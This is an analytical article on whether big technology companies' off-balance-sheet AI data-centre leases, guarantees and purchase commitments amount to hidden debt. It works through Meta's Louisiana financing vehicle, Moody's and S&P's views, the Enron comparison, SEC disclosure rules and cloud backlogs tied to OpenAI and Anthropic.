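Rajiv Jain of the investment firm GQG Partners said that Meta paid one percentage point more for this arrangement than it would have paid to borrow on its own balance sheet, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AI Data Center Boom Carries Huge Default and Demand Risks* (2025). On $27 billion, that is $270 million a year. People who treat the commitments as debt can read this premium as the price of keeping the bonds out of Meta's accounts. But it also pays for Meta's right to leave, because lenders would want more interest from a tenant with a four-year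 lease even if the accounting were the same. Jain's figure doesn't show how much of the premium is due to each.

Meta says it uses these partnerships for flexibility. On a follow-up call about its second-quarter results, its finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts that they let Meta reconsider its computing needs every four years, and that the value of the backstop falls over time (Meta, 2026). By then Meta had announced another venture, with the asset manager BlackRock. A few weeks after the Louisiana deal, Meta raised another $30 billion in the corporate bond market. It could do so partly because the first debt was not on its accounts, according to Asia Business Daily.

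Vehicles of this kind now finance chips as well as buildings. According to GMT8 Press, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged $35 billion for the AI developer Anthropic in June 2026. Anthropic uses the money to obtain Google chips that Broadcom makes, and Broadcom supports the vehicle's debt.

### What happens if the tenant leaves

A simpler example shows how a residual value guarantee divides a loss. Suppose the vehicle that owns a campus owes its lenders $20 billion when the tenant's lease ends. The tenant has guaranteed that the campus will be worth $18 billion and decides not to renew. The vehicle then sells the campus for $12 billion.

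The tenant pays the difference between the guaranteed value and the sale price, $18 billion − $12 billion = $6 billion. The lenders receive the $12 billion from the sale and the $6 billion from the tenant, $18 billion in all, and lose $2 billion. The vehicle's owners get nothing. With D for the debt, G for the guaranteed value and V for the resale value:

Tenant's payment = max(0, G − V)

Lenders' loss = max(0, D − max(V, G))

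| Resale value ($bn) | Tenant pays ($bn) | Lenders lose ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | 0 | 1 |
| 18 | 0 | 2 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 13 | 2 |

The lenders bear the first $2 billion of any shortfall. If the value drops below $18 billion, the tenant bears the rest, provided it can pay. If the tenant had borrowed the $20 billion itself and sold the building for $12 billion, it would have lost $8 billion. Leasing with a guarantee cuts that to $6 billion, so the tenant passes only a quarter of the loss to the lenders.

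The best reason to treat a guaranteed lease as debt in substance is that the tenant must either renew and pay rent or leave and pay the guarantee if the building has lost value. It can leave without paying only if the building has held its value. Most data-centre investors seem to read the contracts this way. Asia Business Daily reports that they expect the technology companies to bear the loss if weaker demand for AI lowers the value of the buildings.

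### Moody's criticism of the rules

Moody's February report explains how both of those payments can stay off the balance sheet under accounting rules that test each one separately. A tenant counts rent from a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a likelihood above 70%. The tenant records a payment under the guarantee only if it is "probable". No such payment can fall due until the lease ends.

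Suppose the tenant in the example thinks it has a 60% chance of renewing for four years at $3 billion a year. Since 60% is below the threshold for renewal, it leaves out the $12 billion of rent. The 40% chance of leaving isn't probable either, so it leaves out the $6 billion guarantee payment too. Yet if the building's value has fallen to $12 billion, the tenant is certain to pay one or the other. The expected cost is 0.6 × $12 billion + 0.4 × $6 billion = $9.6 billion, and the balance sheet shows none of it. (The $12 billion would at least buy four more years' use of the building, whereas the $6 billion would buy nothing.)

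The choice of lease term makes a large difference to Meta's opening liability for Hyperion, even though Meta will use the same buildings either way. If the rent stays level at $3.1 billion a year and the discount rate is 5%, the liability is about $10.9 billion with a four-year term and about $38 billion with a 20-year term.

Moody's doesn't accuse the companies of misusing the rules, and it accepts that a company can fairly claim to be unsure whether it will renew a lease. US data-centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, and tenants generally recorded the period for which they expected to earn revenue from the building. AI has shortened the first term because the main equipment lasts only four to six years. A tenant that renews must usually also pay for new chips, and it may have to decide six or seven years after signing.

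It objects that a company that is honestly uncertain now records a smaller liability. The rules are also unusually lenient about the guarantee. A company that guarantees someone else's debt normally records the guarantee at fair value from the start, but a residual value guarantee inside a lease is exempt. As long as the end of the lease isn't probable, the company doesn't have to update investors on what the guarantee might cost, even if the building's value is falling. Moody's said it might add its own estimate of renewals and guarantees to a company's debt. Gonzales told IFR that the accounting for the Louisiana deal was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction".

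The rival agency S&P, which Beignet had hired to assess the structure, disagreed and decided in October 2025 not to add the guarantee to Meta's debt. An outside appraisal valued the campus far above the guaranteed amount, so S&P expected Meta to owe nothing if it left. S&P acknowledged that the site's importance to Meta's business would normally be a reason to count the debt as Meta's own, but it judged that the deal gave Meta enough freedom to leave.

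The two agencies differ mainly on how far to rely on the appraisal. Meta is most likely to leave if it needs less computing power than it expected, and in that case other possible tenants may need less too. The campus could then sell for much less than it was valued at during a boom. But Meta might leave only because its chips or plans had changed, and another company might readily take the space. S&P's figure of zero is reasonable in that case, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if demand fell more widely, which is what worries the critics.

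Guaranteed leases predate the AI boom and are also used outside the technology industry. The data vendor Hudson Labs notes that the drinks company Keurig Dr Pepper had sixteen with separate vehicles at the end of 2024, and that it too considered payment under the guarantees improbable. The accounting gap existed before the AI boom, but the sums were much smaller.

### How much of such a deal the totals include

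The totals include only parts of the Louisiana deal. Nikkei's July count included the first four years' rent but not the guarantee, which the later counts added.

| Part of the deal | Amount ($bn) | In Nikkei's count | In later counts with guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for the first four years | 12.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Residual value guarantee | Up to 28 | No | Yes |
| Rent if Meta renews for 16 more years | About 49, if rent stays level | No | No |
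| Beignet's debt | 27.3 | No | No |

倪 says Nikkei used the deal as an example of growing hidden debt. The deal illustrates the method well, but its $12.3 billion is only about 3% of the $420 billion that Nikkei counted for Meta. Even with the guarantee included, it makes up only 1.3% of the $3.18 trillion in the mid-2026 rebuild. Most of Meta's leases also need not follow the same pattern. Their terms range from just over one year to 30 years, and a long lease with no option to end early adds nearly all its fixed rent to the count from the start.

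If the commitments are treated as debt, the totals understate that debt by leaving out lease renewals that tenants may well need. They also overstate it by counting future rent without discounting it to present value and by counting guarantees at their maximum.

### Cancellable and short-dated orders

The argument is weaker for purchase commitments, which make up about 61% of the rebuilt $3.18 trillion. A lease gives the tenant a building that someone else has paid for. The buyer in an ordinary chip order has received nothing yet and will probably pay soon after delivery. Some orders are also easy to change or cancel. Axios notes that even firm contracts could in theory be renegotiated, and that the timing of much of the spending is unclear.

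Meta's accounts partly answer the question of whether the commitments can be canceled, because its $454.5 billion covers only contracts that it calls non-cancelable. Meta separately reports a promise to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity, an amount that shrinks if the provider finds other customers. 金融界's total of about $825 billion for Meta includes that promise, but leaving it out lowers the total by less than 2%. Meta also leaves out clean-energy contracts with no minimum volume. The other companies don't all exclude the same kinds of contracts, so the answer is less certain for them.

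In March, Meta expected to pay $89.9 billion of its $237.7 billion of contracts by the end of 2027. That looks more like a two-year budget than a long-term loan, but a near due date doesn't let a company put off a payment, and commercial paper counts as borrowing even though it usually falls due within months. By September, the amount due in 2027 alone had reached $121.4 billion, up from $81.7 billion three months earlier. Morgan Stanley's analysts care about such contracts because the contracts determine where cash will go before any of it appears in capital expenditure.

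Renegotiating would also cost the buyer money. A supplier that has borrowed to expand for an order still owes its lenders if the buyer cuts the order, so it has good reason to demand compensation. This makes the commitment firmer, but the loan is still the supplier's debt.

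## The case that these are disclosed contracts, not hidden debt

Kam Leung published a check of Nikkei's $1.65 trillion total on 23 July 2026, two days after Nikkei published it. He reproduced the total from the companies' filings but called the claim misleading. He argued that the companies had about $430 billion of debt, all of it on their balance sheets. The $1.65 trillion was a separate sum of "disclosed but unrecognized future commitments", though he accepted that some of these were debt-like.

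Leung published the article on the blog of Finterm, a financial data vendor, and took his figures from Finterm's software, so the article also advertises a product. But he linked to the filings and showed his calculations, and other sources support most of his numbers.

### Checking Leung's totals

Meta's accounts for March confirm its share of the purchase commitments in Leung's total. The main gap in the company figures given earlier was Amazon's total. *Hidden Debt* (2026), an article on the investment site Advisor Perspectives, puts it at $210 billion, the smallest of the five.

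| Company | Uncommenced leases ($bn) | Purchase commitments ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 183 | 238 |
| Microsoft | 197 | 142 |
| Oracle | 261 | About 12 |
| Amazon | 106 | 104 |
| Alphabet | About 75, by subtraction | 332 |
| Leung's total | 821 | 829 |

The figure for Oracle's purchases is Nikkei's total for the company minus its leases. It brings the purchase column to $828 billion, within about $1 billion of Leung's total. The lease column is less well tested because Alphabet's figure is the lease total minus the other four companies' leases.

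The $430 billion of borrowings is also plausible. At the end of 2025, the same companies had about $586 billion of debt by Moody's adjusted measure, which adds leases already in use.

### Why an order is not a loan

Unlike a lender, a chip supplier has not yet handed anything over. Larkfield, the invented company from earlier, has a $40 million bank loan and a $20 million chip order. If the chip supplier goes out of business before delivery, Larkfield doesn't have to pay for the chips, but if the bank does, Larkfield still owes $40 million to whoever takes over the loan.

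The consequences also differ if Larkfield itself runs short of cash. Lenders can usually demand the whole loan back once a borrower misses a payment, but a supplier generally has to claim for what it has lost, and that loss is smaller if it can sell the chips to someone else.

Moody's analysts want investors to pay more attention to the unrecorded leases, but they don't accuse the companies of dodging a liability. David Gonzales told Fortune that the companies "have not yet received the services to trigger this liability", and added that they would receive them. Leung would agree with both points, but he objects to calling the contracts debt now, when some of them will never become debt.

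### The wrong comparison

In *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn*, Nikkei reported that the hidden debt exceeded "the roughly $1.35 trillion in debt reflected on their balance sheets". Leung found that the balance sheets add up to $1.35 trillion only if every liability counts as debt. Those liabilities include deferred revenue, which is money customers have paid for services they have not yet received. A cloud company normally settles deferred revenue by providing the service, not by repaying the money.

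Nikkei seems to have made the same mistake with Meta. It put Meta's off-balance-sheet debt at about $420 billion, "nearly triple its recorded debt", which implies recorded debt of at least $140 billion. But Meta's long-term debt was $80.9 billion in September, after another six months of heavy spending, so Nikkei's figure for recorded debt must include many other liabilities.

The correction makes the commitments look larger relative to the companies' debt, because they were 1.2 times total liabilities but 3.8 times borrowings. Morgan Stanley's August count gives a similar ratio for seven companies, with more than $3.1 trillion of commitments against about $770 billion of recorded debt and leases, according to Axios. Leung is right that Nikkei compared the wrong things, but the right comparison doesn't reassure a reader worried about how much the companies have promised to pay.

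### What discounting does

Leung also objected that Nikkei had compared payments due up to 30 years ahead with liabilities as they stand today. The companies don't publish a full payment schedule for their uncommenced leases, so any estimate of what discounting does to them rests on assumptions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that all $821.4 billion of leases begin on the same day, that the tenants pay in 15 equal yearly instalments, and that the discount rate is 5%. Each instalment is $821.4 billion / 15 = $54.76 billion. By the annuity formula given earlier:

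PV = $54.76 billion × [1 − (1.05)^−15] ÷ 0.05 = $568 billion

That is 31% less than the plain sum. Longer leases and higher rates reduce it further:

| Length of leases | Value at 4% ($bn) | Value at 5% ($bn) | Value at 7% ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 666 | 634 | 577 |
| 15 years | 609 | 568 | 499 |
| 20 years | 558 | 512 | 435 |

These are values on the day the leases begin. If that day is two years away, the $568 billion is worth about $516 billion now.

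Olga Usvyatsky, who writes about accounting on Substack, made a similar estimate for the $904 billion of uncommenced leases that the Wall Street Journal counted at nine companies. *Big Tech Off-Balance Sheet Concerns*, an article from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, quotes her calculation. The companies' existing leases were recorded at about 20% less than the payments still to come, and applying the same discount to the $904 billion gave about $723 billion. Usvyatsky offered this only as an illustration, and MBI Deep Dives thinks the $723 billion is too high, because many existing leases have only a few years left while many of the new ones will run for 15 to 20 years. At a 5% discount rate, a lease with equal payments is discounted by 20% if it runs for between eight and nine years.

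Discounting reduces purchase commitments less than leases because most fall due sooner. As another illustration, if the companies paid Leung's $829.2 billion evenly over five years, its present value at 5% would be $718 billion. Adding the leases brings the total to $1.29 trillion, which is 22% less than Nikkei's headline figure but still three times the companies' borrowings.

Discounting matters even less for the $3.2 trillion, since leases make up only about a third of the mid-2026 rebuild. With the same 15-year term and 5% discount rate, its $1.14 trillion of leases would fall to about $790 billion and its overall total would fall by 11%. Most of the case against calling these commitments "debt" therefore depends on what the contracts are rather than on how to value them.

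### Where a reader can find the figures

Alphabet's quarterly report for June 2026 is free on the SEC's website, and a search for "commitments" leads to two passages, both quoted by MBI Deep Dives. In the passage on its cash needs, Alphabet reports $811.0 billion of "material purchase commitments and other contractual obligations", of which $200.7 billion was short-term. In the other, it reports $707.0 billion of commitments under certain long-term agreements, mostly for supplies, and says it expects to fulfil the supply and content contracts by about 2030.

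Meta likewise updates its figure for non-cancelable contracts every quarter. In June it was $349.3 billion, between the March and September totals given earlier. A shareholder could have followed the increase without Nikkei's reporting.

Fortune (2026) repeated Nikkei's label but called the practices legitimate and "not totally hidden", because companies often disclose them in the notes. The companies also don't play down how much they are spending. Matt Britzman, an analyst at the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, said in City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount* that it was "not like these companies are trying to hide their ambitions", since forecasts put 2026 capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft above $600 billion.

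That argument addresses only part of the complaint, since capital expenditure excludes most of the future payments. Leung's reconstruction is better evidence, because it would have been impossible if the companies had concealed the contracts.

### How Enron was different

Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt*, reported Nikkei's count under a headline about "the trick that toppled Enron" and wrote that the money was tied up in off-balance-sheet vehicles. That is wrong for most of the total, which is the companies' own leases and orders. Iacone (2026), in *Big Tech AI Spree Revives Accounting Devices That Toppled Enron*, limited the Enron comparison to the financing vehicles that technology companies now use, and warned that these can mask how much debt the companies are taking on. The analyst Gil Luria told Bloomberg Law, which published Iacone's article,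 that Enron's crime was hiding its vehicles, not having them.

Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, had been running partnerships that did business with the company. William Powers, a law school dean who led an inquiry for Enron's board, told senators in *Senate Hearing 107-773* that Fastow had made at least $30 million from them. Enron could have legally kept the partnerships' debt off its balance sheet if it had structured the deals properly, but it broke the accounting rules. When it corrected its accounts, its reported debt rose by between $561 million and $711 million for each year from 1997 to 2000.

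Some of the partnerships' deals had no real business purpose. Enron had recorded gains on its investments in other companies and didn't want to record losses if their prices fell, so it arranged for outside entities called Raptors to cover any losses. But the Raptors' main asset was Enron's own stock. If an investment lost $40 million, a Raptor would pay Enron $40 million in Enron shares, so in effect Enron was paying itself. When the investments and Enron's share price fell together, the Raptors could no longer cover the losses. Powers found that these deals had inflated Enron's earnings by more than $1 billion over 15 months, which was more than 70% of the earnings it reported for that period.

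Data-centre leases and chip orders serve a real business purpose, and leaving them off the balance sheet before delivery follows accounting rules. Meta's Louisiana venture looks more like Enron's partnerships because its debt sits in a separate vehicle. But outside investors put in most of the money and can lose it, and Meta discloses the rent and the most it could owe under its guarantee.

Luria's remark simplifies what Enron did, because Enron did mention the partnerships in its SEC filings. The Powers report called those disclosures "obtuse" and found that they "failed to convey the substance of what was going on", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. CNN/Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) quoted the report's finding that managers had "spent considerable time and effort" on telling shareholders as little as possible. The Senate Permanent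 Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) also faulted the directors for failing to ensure adequate disclosure of billions of dollars of off-the-books activity.

To be cleared of hiding something, a company must therefore disclose enough for readers to work out how much it might owe and why, not just mention the obligation in the notes. The technology companies' purchase commitments and leases meet that standard much better than Enron's partnerships did. The guarantees are less clear, because readers can find the maximum payment but have little information about how likely it is.

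### The table that companies no longer have to publish

After Enron and other scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which directed the SEC to require better disclosure of off-balance-sheet arrangements. The SEC's *Disclosure in Management's Discussion and Analysis about Off-Balance Sheet Arrangements* (2003) required companies to explain these arrangements in a separate section of their reports and list their contractual obligations in a table.

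The SEC first proposed a broad definition of an off-balance-sheet arrangement. Many commenters objected that it would take in routine contracts such as leases and minimum purchase commitments. The SEC narrowed the definition so that routine arrangements would not obscure more important ones, and the final version focused on guarantees, certain derivatives and interests in outside entities. That definition would clearly cover the $115 billion of guarantees in the rebuilt $3.18 trillion total. Ordinary leases and orders belonged in the table of contractual obligations.

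For Larkfield, with an invented repayment schedule, that table would have looked roughly like this after it ordered its chips:

| Payments due ($m) | Total | Under 1 year | 1 to 3 years | 3 to 5 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loan | 40 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Leases | 12 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Chip order | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 16 | 13 | 15 |

The table added loans, leases and orders together without discounting them, much as Nikkei later added leases and orders. But the SEC called the total "contractual obligations", and readers could see how much of it was borrowing and when each part fell due.

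In November 2020 the SEC voted three to two to drop the requirement, as the law-firm blog Cooley PubCo reported. The SEC's *Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information* (2021) said that much of the information now appeared in the notes, often with electronic tags that let investors extract and compare it. It also said that the table covered every contract, however small, and that one multinational with hundreds of subsidiaries had complained about the time it took to prepare.

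Companies must now discuss their material cash requirements over the next 12 months and beyond, including the type of obligation and the relevant period, but they can choose the format. The SEC also replaced the separate section on off-balance-sheet arrangements with an instruction to cover them in the wider discussion. One objector warned that this would let managers hide such arrangements, but the SEC replied that putting them in context would help investors understand them.

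Lee and Crenshaw (2020), in *Joint Statement by Commissioners Lee and Crenshaw on Amendments to Regulation S-K*, said they voted against the rule because they feared that dropping the table would at best obscure information about companies' purchase obligations and at worst make some of it inaccessible. Accounting standards don't always require companies to disclose these obligations, and the figures don't consistently appear elsewhere in filings. The commissioners noted that researchers had recently used the tables to compare cruise lines' near-term obligations with the revenue they might lose in the pandemic. The SEC acknowledged that the table was not entirely duplicative and that some information could be lost.

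### Why the disclosures are hard to compare

The worst of those fears has not come true for the largest technology companies, which still publish totals for their purchase commitments. But the totals no longer match in scope or timing. MBI Deep Dives compared what four of them disclosed in mid-2026:

| Company | Total disclosed ($bn) | How the company divides it by date |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About 650 | Each of the next five years, then the rest |
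| Microsoft | About 502 | Next fiscal year, then the rest |
| Alphabet | 811 | Next 12 months, then the rest |
| Meta | 349, without uncommenced leases | Rest of 2026, then 2027, then the rest |

Amazon chose to keep publishing a detailed table. Its $650 billion total is about three times the $210 billion in Nikkei's count, partly because it is more recent and probably also because it includes bonds and leases already on the balance sheet. An investor who ranked the four companies by these totals would be comparing different things.

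In its filing, Alphabet doesn't explain the $104 billion difference between its $811 billion and $707 billion totals. MBI Deep Dives infers that much of it is equipment on order outside the long-term agreements. The mid-2026 rebuild used the smaller figure, so its $3.18 trillion total may leave out some of Alphabet's commitments.

The contracts have also changed since the SEC dropped the table. Lee and Crenshaw cited a 2018 paper by Kwang J. Lee, who found that companies tended to limit purchase obligations to about a year beyond the current one, which let them adjust orders as demand changed. By June 2026, three-quarters of Alphabet's $811 billion was due more than 12 months ahead. Alphabet no longer has to break the total down by year, although a breakdown would be more useful now than it was in 2020.

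### What still binds the companies

Some of the contracts set only minimum quantities, and others require payment only when the supplier reaches a milestone, so a single total doesn't show how much a company could avoid paying. Leung doesn't argue, though, that the companies can ignore the contracts.

Alphabet's energy agreements aren't debt, because the company hasn't borrowed any money, but they are still hard to escape. They last between two and 26 years, with obligations through 2054, and generally combine take-or-pay minimums with what Alphabet calls "substantive termination fees". If Alphabet closed a data centre in 2035 and had no other use for the power, it might have to keep paying for electricity it didn't need, or pay to end the contract.

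## The case that customers' orders will pay for the commitments

The companies reply to critics that customers have already ordered the capacity they are building. Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, said its investment was not speculative, according to a summary of the Nikkei study by the Chinese technology site IT之家. At the end of March 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together had about $1.45 trillion of signed orders, not far short of the $1.65 trillion of commitments that Nikkei counted at five companies.

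Other executives make the same case. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attributed its cloud growth to "strong demand for our AI products and infrastructure" and said that orders had nearly doubled in three months. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that if demand weakens, "you just slow down what is, in fact, the largest component", as the investor and blogger Tunguz reported. That component is processors, which make up roughly two-thirds of Microsoft's capital expenditure. Microsoft can slow spending on chips it has yet to order, but not on chips it has firmly committed to buy or on leases it has signed.

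### What backlog measures

Backlog is revenue that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet earned. Companies report it in their filings as "remaining performance obligations." Suppose Larkfield signs a contract to supply $12 million of computing a year for three years. Its backlog rises by $36 million that day and falls by $12 million a year as it provides the service. If the customer pays the first $12 million in advance, that sum stays in the backlog until Larkfield provides the service.

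Another customer spends $20 million a year with Larkfield but adds nothing to the backlog, because it pays by the hour and can stop at any time. US rules also let companies leave out contracts with an original term of a year or less. A cloud company with many regular customers will therefore sell more than its backlog shows. Backlog also excludes what a company earns from using its data centres for its own products, such as search advertising.

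On the other hand, backlog is revenue, not profit. Larkfield has to pay for chips, electricity and staff to earn its $36 million. It also earns nothing until it delivers, so if a data centre opens late, the income is late too. Anthropic's payments to its cloud suppliers, for example, fall due only as the suppliers hand over capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

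The companies don't all measure the same thing. Microsoft's figure covers all its commercial products, including office software, and S&P Global (2025) notes that the figure includes deferred revenue.

### Orders since March

Evans, the founder of the trade site Cloud Wars, lists the company figures behind the $1.45 trillion. The June figures for Microsoft come from Tunguz, those for Google from its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and those for Amazon from VectorShift's summary of its results. The September figures come from *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026), a guide from the investment newsletter Second Order.

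| Backlog ($bn) | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 | When the September backlog falls due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 627 | 678 | 677 | 2.3 years left on average |
| AWS | 364 | 496 | 578 | 6.1 years left on average |
| Google Cloud | 462 | 514 | 561 | Just over 55% within two years |
| Total | 1,453 | 1,688 | 1,816 | |

Orders at the three companies grew by 25% in six months. On the like-for-like measure worked out earlier, commitments at the group of five grew by at least 60% between the March and June filings, though a year of Microsoft's purchases inflated that figure. Even so, the companies' commitments have been growing faster than their customers' orders.

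The orders don't look too large to fulfil. Google Cloud has to deliver about $308 billion of its backlog within two years, or an average of $154 billion a year. Its revenue in the September quarter was $30.7 billion, an annual rate of $123 billion, so it needs to supply about 25% more to meet existing orders. Its revenue had more than doubled over the previous year. The increase is achievable if the new buildings open on time, even though Google must also serve customers who pay as they go.

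### Orders beside commitments

The March figures can go next to Nikkei's count of commitments, with Oracle added. Oracle's figures are for the end of May.

| Company | Commitments ($bn) | Backlog ($bn) | Backlog for each $1 of commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 273 | 638 | $2.34 |
| Microsoft | 339 | 627 | $1.85 |
| Amazon | 210 | 364 | $1.73 |
| Alphabet | About 407 | 462 | $1.14 |
| Meta | About 420 | None in these counts | None |

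In the comparison most favourable to the companies, which leaves out Meta, the other four had $1.70 of orders for each dollar of commitments in March. By June they had about $1.20, as their backlog had risen to $2.33 trillion and their commitments to between $1.9 trillion and $2.0 trillion. Part of the fall comes from the March figure's use of outdated data for Microsoft's purchases. The June commitments estimate takes the five-company totals from Morgan Stanley and Moody's and subtracts Meta's $349 billion of contracts and the roughly $347 billion of uncommenced leases that 董 reports from the Wall Street Journal in *AI暗雷！美科技巨头表外负债膨胀至3万亿美元，约为年资本开支的5倍*.

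Alphabet's position changed most. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's September filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of leases that have not yet started. The company's total order backlog, which includes slightly more than Google Cloud's, was $567.7 billion, or 54 cents for each dollar it had promised to spend, excluding another $98.5 billion of guarantees. Alphabet also uses its chips and electricity for search, video and its own AI models, and some of the purchases are video rights, so there is no reason to expect cloud orders to cover the whole sum. But customers' existing orders can account for only about half of Alphabet's commitments.

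Customers' orders cover almost none of Meta's commitments, because Meta rents out little capacity. In September it had $810 billion in non-cancelable contracts and in leases that had not yet started. To pay for them, it has to earn more from advertising and from its own AI products. Meta is also a customer of other data-centre operators.

Oracle has the highest ratio because its contracts are unusual. Most of its backlog consists of large AI contracts under which customers either paid for the chips in advance or supplied their own, according to Aesop Academy (2026). Customers therefore bear much of the equipment cost, which helps explain why Oracle had only about $12 billion of purchase commitments, compared with $261 billion of leases.

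A ratio above one doesn't show that the orders will cover the costs, because the orders and the commitments can span very different periods. Take the 15-year lease at $1 billion a year from earlier, and suppose a customer orders $16 billion of computing there over five years. The backlog then exceeds the $15 billion lease commitment. Over the five years, the cloud company pays, say, $8 billion for chips, $2 billion for power and staff, and $5 billion in rent. It has $1 billion left and still owes $10 billion of rent for the ten years after the order ends. Whether the deal makes money depends on a renewal, which neither total includes, and by then the chips will probably need replacing.

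This matters more for some companies than others. Microsoft's orders have an average of 2.3 years left, although many are ordinary software subscriptions that customers tend to renew. AWS's longer orders match long leases more closely, but they are longer partly because its contracts with AI developers are large.

### How much depends on OpenAI and Anthropic

Two customers account for a large part of the backlog. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) describes a running tally of signed AI computing contracts, counted at face value and including optional maximums. OpenAI has signed $730.4 billion of them, Anthropic $671.5 billion, and Microsoft, the third-largest buyer, $70.9 billion.

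Setting those contracts against each supplier's latest backlog gives a rough measure of its dependence.

| Supplier | Backlog ($bn) | Contracts with the two developers ($bn) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 638 | About 300, all OpenAI | 47% |
| Microsoft | 677 | About 295 | 44% |
| AWS | 578 | 248 | 43% |
| Google Cloud | 561 | 121 to 200, Anthropic | 22% to 36% |
| Total | 2,454 | 964 to 1,043 | 39% to 43% |

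These shares are probably a little high, since the developers have already used some of what they ordered and some of the maximums may never become firm orders. But other evidence also suggests that the shares are large. According to Parekh's *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*, The Information, a technology news site, attributed about half of AWS's backlog in the spring to the two developers. In the first quarter, a $100 billion increase in OpenAI's order made up more than 80% of the growth in AWS's backlog.

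For Microsoft there is a second way to estimate the share. Its backlog grew by about $310 billion in the year to June, from $368 billion to $678 billion, and Hood said that it grew by 25% without OpenAI. If OpenAI's part of the opening figure was x, then in billions:

OpenAI's part in June 2026 = 678 − 1.25 × (368 − x) = 218 + 1.25x

If x is zero, OpenAI's part is $218 billion, or 32% of the total. Tunguz puts it at nearly half, which would require OpenAI to have had around $70 billion on order a year earlier. Microsoft's own disclosure falls in between. Rallies' *Microsoft’s Cloud Backlog Hits $625B With 45% Tied to OpenAI* (2026) reports a 45% share, or $281 billion. If OpenAI's orders have stayed at that level, they are now 41% of the backlog.

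Anthropic's share of Google Cloud's backlog is the hardest to determine. Tech Jack Solutions reported that a $200 billion commitment from Anthropic would be more than 40% of the backlog at the time, but Anthropic's later filing for its stock-market listing gives a firm minimum of only $121.3 billion. Alphabet hasn't published its own figure, and Cape Fear Advisors points out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Anthropic's suppliers include its largest deals in their accounts only as part of totals.

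The June comparison looks much weaker without the two developers. Subtracting the lower estimate of their orders, $964 billion, from the four companies' $2.33 trillion leaves $1.36 trillion, or about 70 cents of orders for each dollar of commitments. This isn't a forecast, since the companies would presumably have signed fewer leases and bought fewer chips without these customers, but it shows that the claim of full coverage depends on the two developers paying.

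### What the two have promised

Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is more than AIStockWire's figure, probably because it includes leases and other purchases. Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which leaves about half the total for after 2030.

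Much of this is firm. According to Sean, Anthropic must pay its three main cloud suppliers at least $276.2 billion, even if it leaves capacity idle. Google is due $121.3 billion of that, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Across all of Anthropic's contracts, AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. Anthropic can still end any of the three cloud contracts if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, and it can drop parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft doesn't deliver.

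OpenAI has made no comparable filing, and the cancellation terms of most of its contracts are not public. The Decoder's *Tech giants take on record debt to finance the AI race* reported that in late 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was defending plans to spend $1.4 trillion. AIStockWire could find signed contracts for about half that amount.

These promises are themselves off-balance-sheet commitments. Anthropic's $110 billion is backlog to Amazon and a future bill to Anthropic, and Amazon relies on it when it signs its own contracts for chips and buildings. Anthropic's customers are less tightly bound than Anthropic is. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that they can leave at any time. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calls the business thriving but treats the $441 billion as the caveat. A non-cancelable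 contract protects Amazon if Anthropic wants to leave, but is much less useful if Anthropic can't pay.

Investors already treat the suppliers as exposed. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was running well below a figure circulated a few weeks earlier, mainly because of a difference in definitions. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) says that Oracle's shares fell 6% and Nvidia's 3% that day, after the report, but does not say that the report caused the falls.

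### Following the money in a circular deal

Some of the money for the orders comes from the suppliers. Critics call it circular investment when a cloud or chip company buys shares in an AI developer and the developer spends the money on that company's products. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among Anthropic's investors, and all four also sell Anthropic computing power or chips.

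On 18 November 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Part of the investment reached Anthropic in a share sale in February 2026. Anthropic pays Microsoft as it uses Azure, and Microsoft reports cloud revenue. Microsoft buys many of the chips for Azure from Nvidia, which reports chip revenue. Some of Nvidia's money can thus return to Nvidia through Anthropic and Microsoft.

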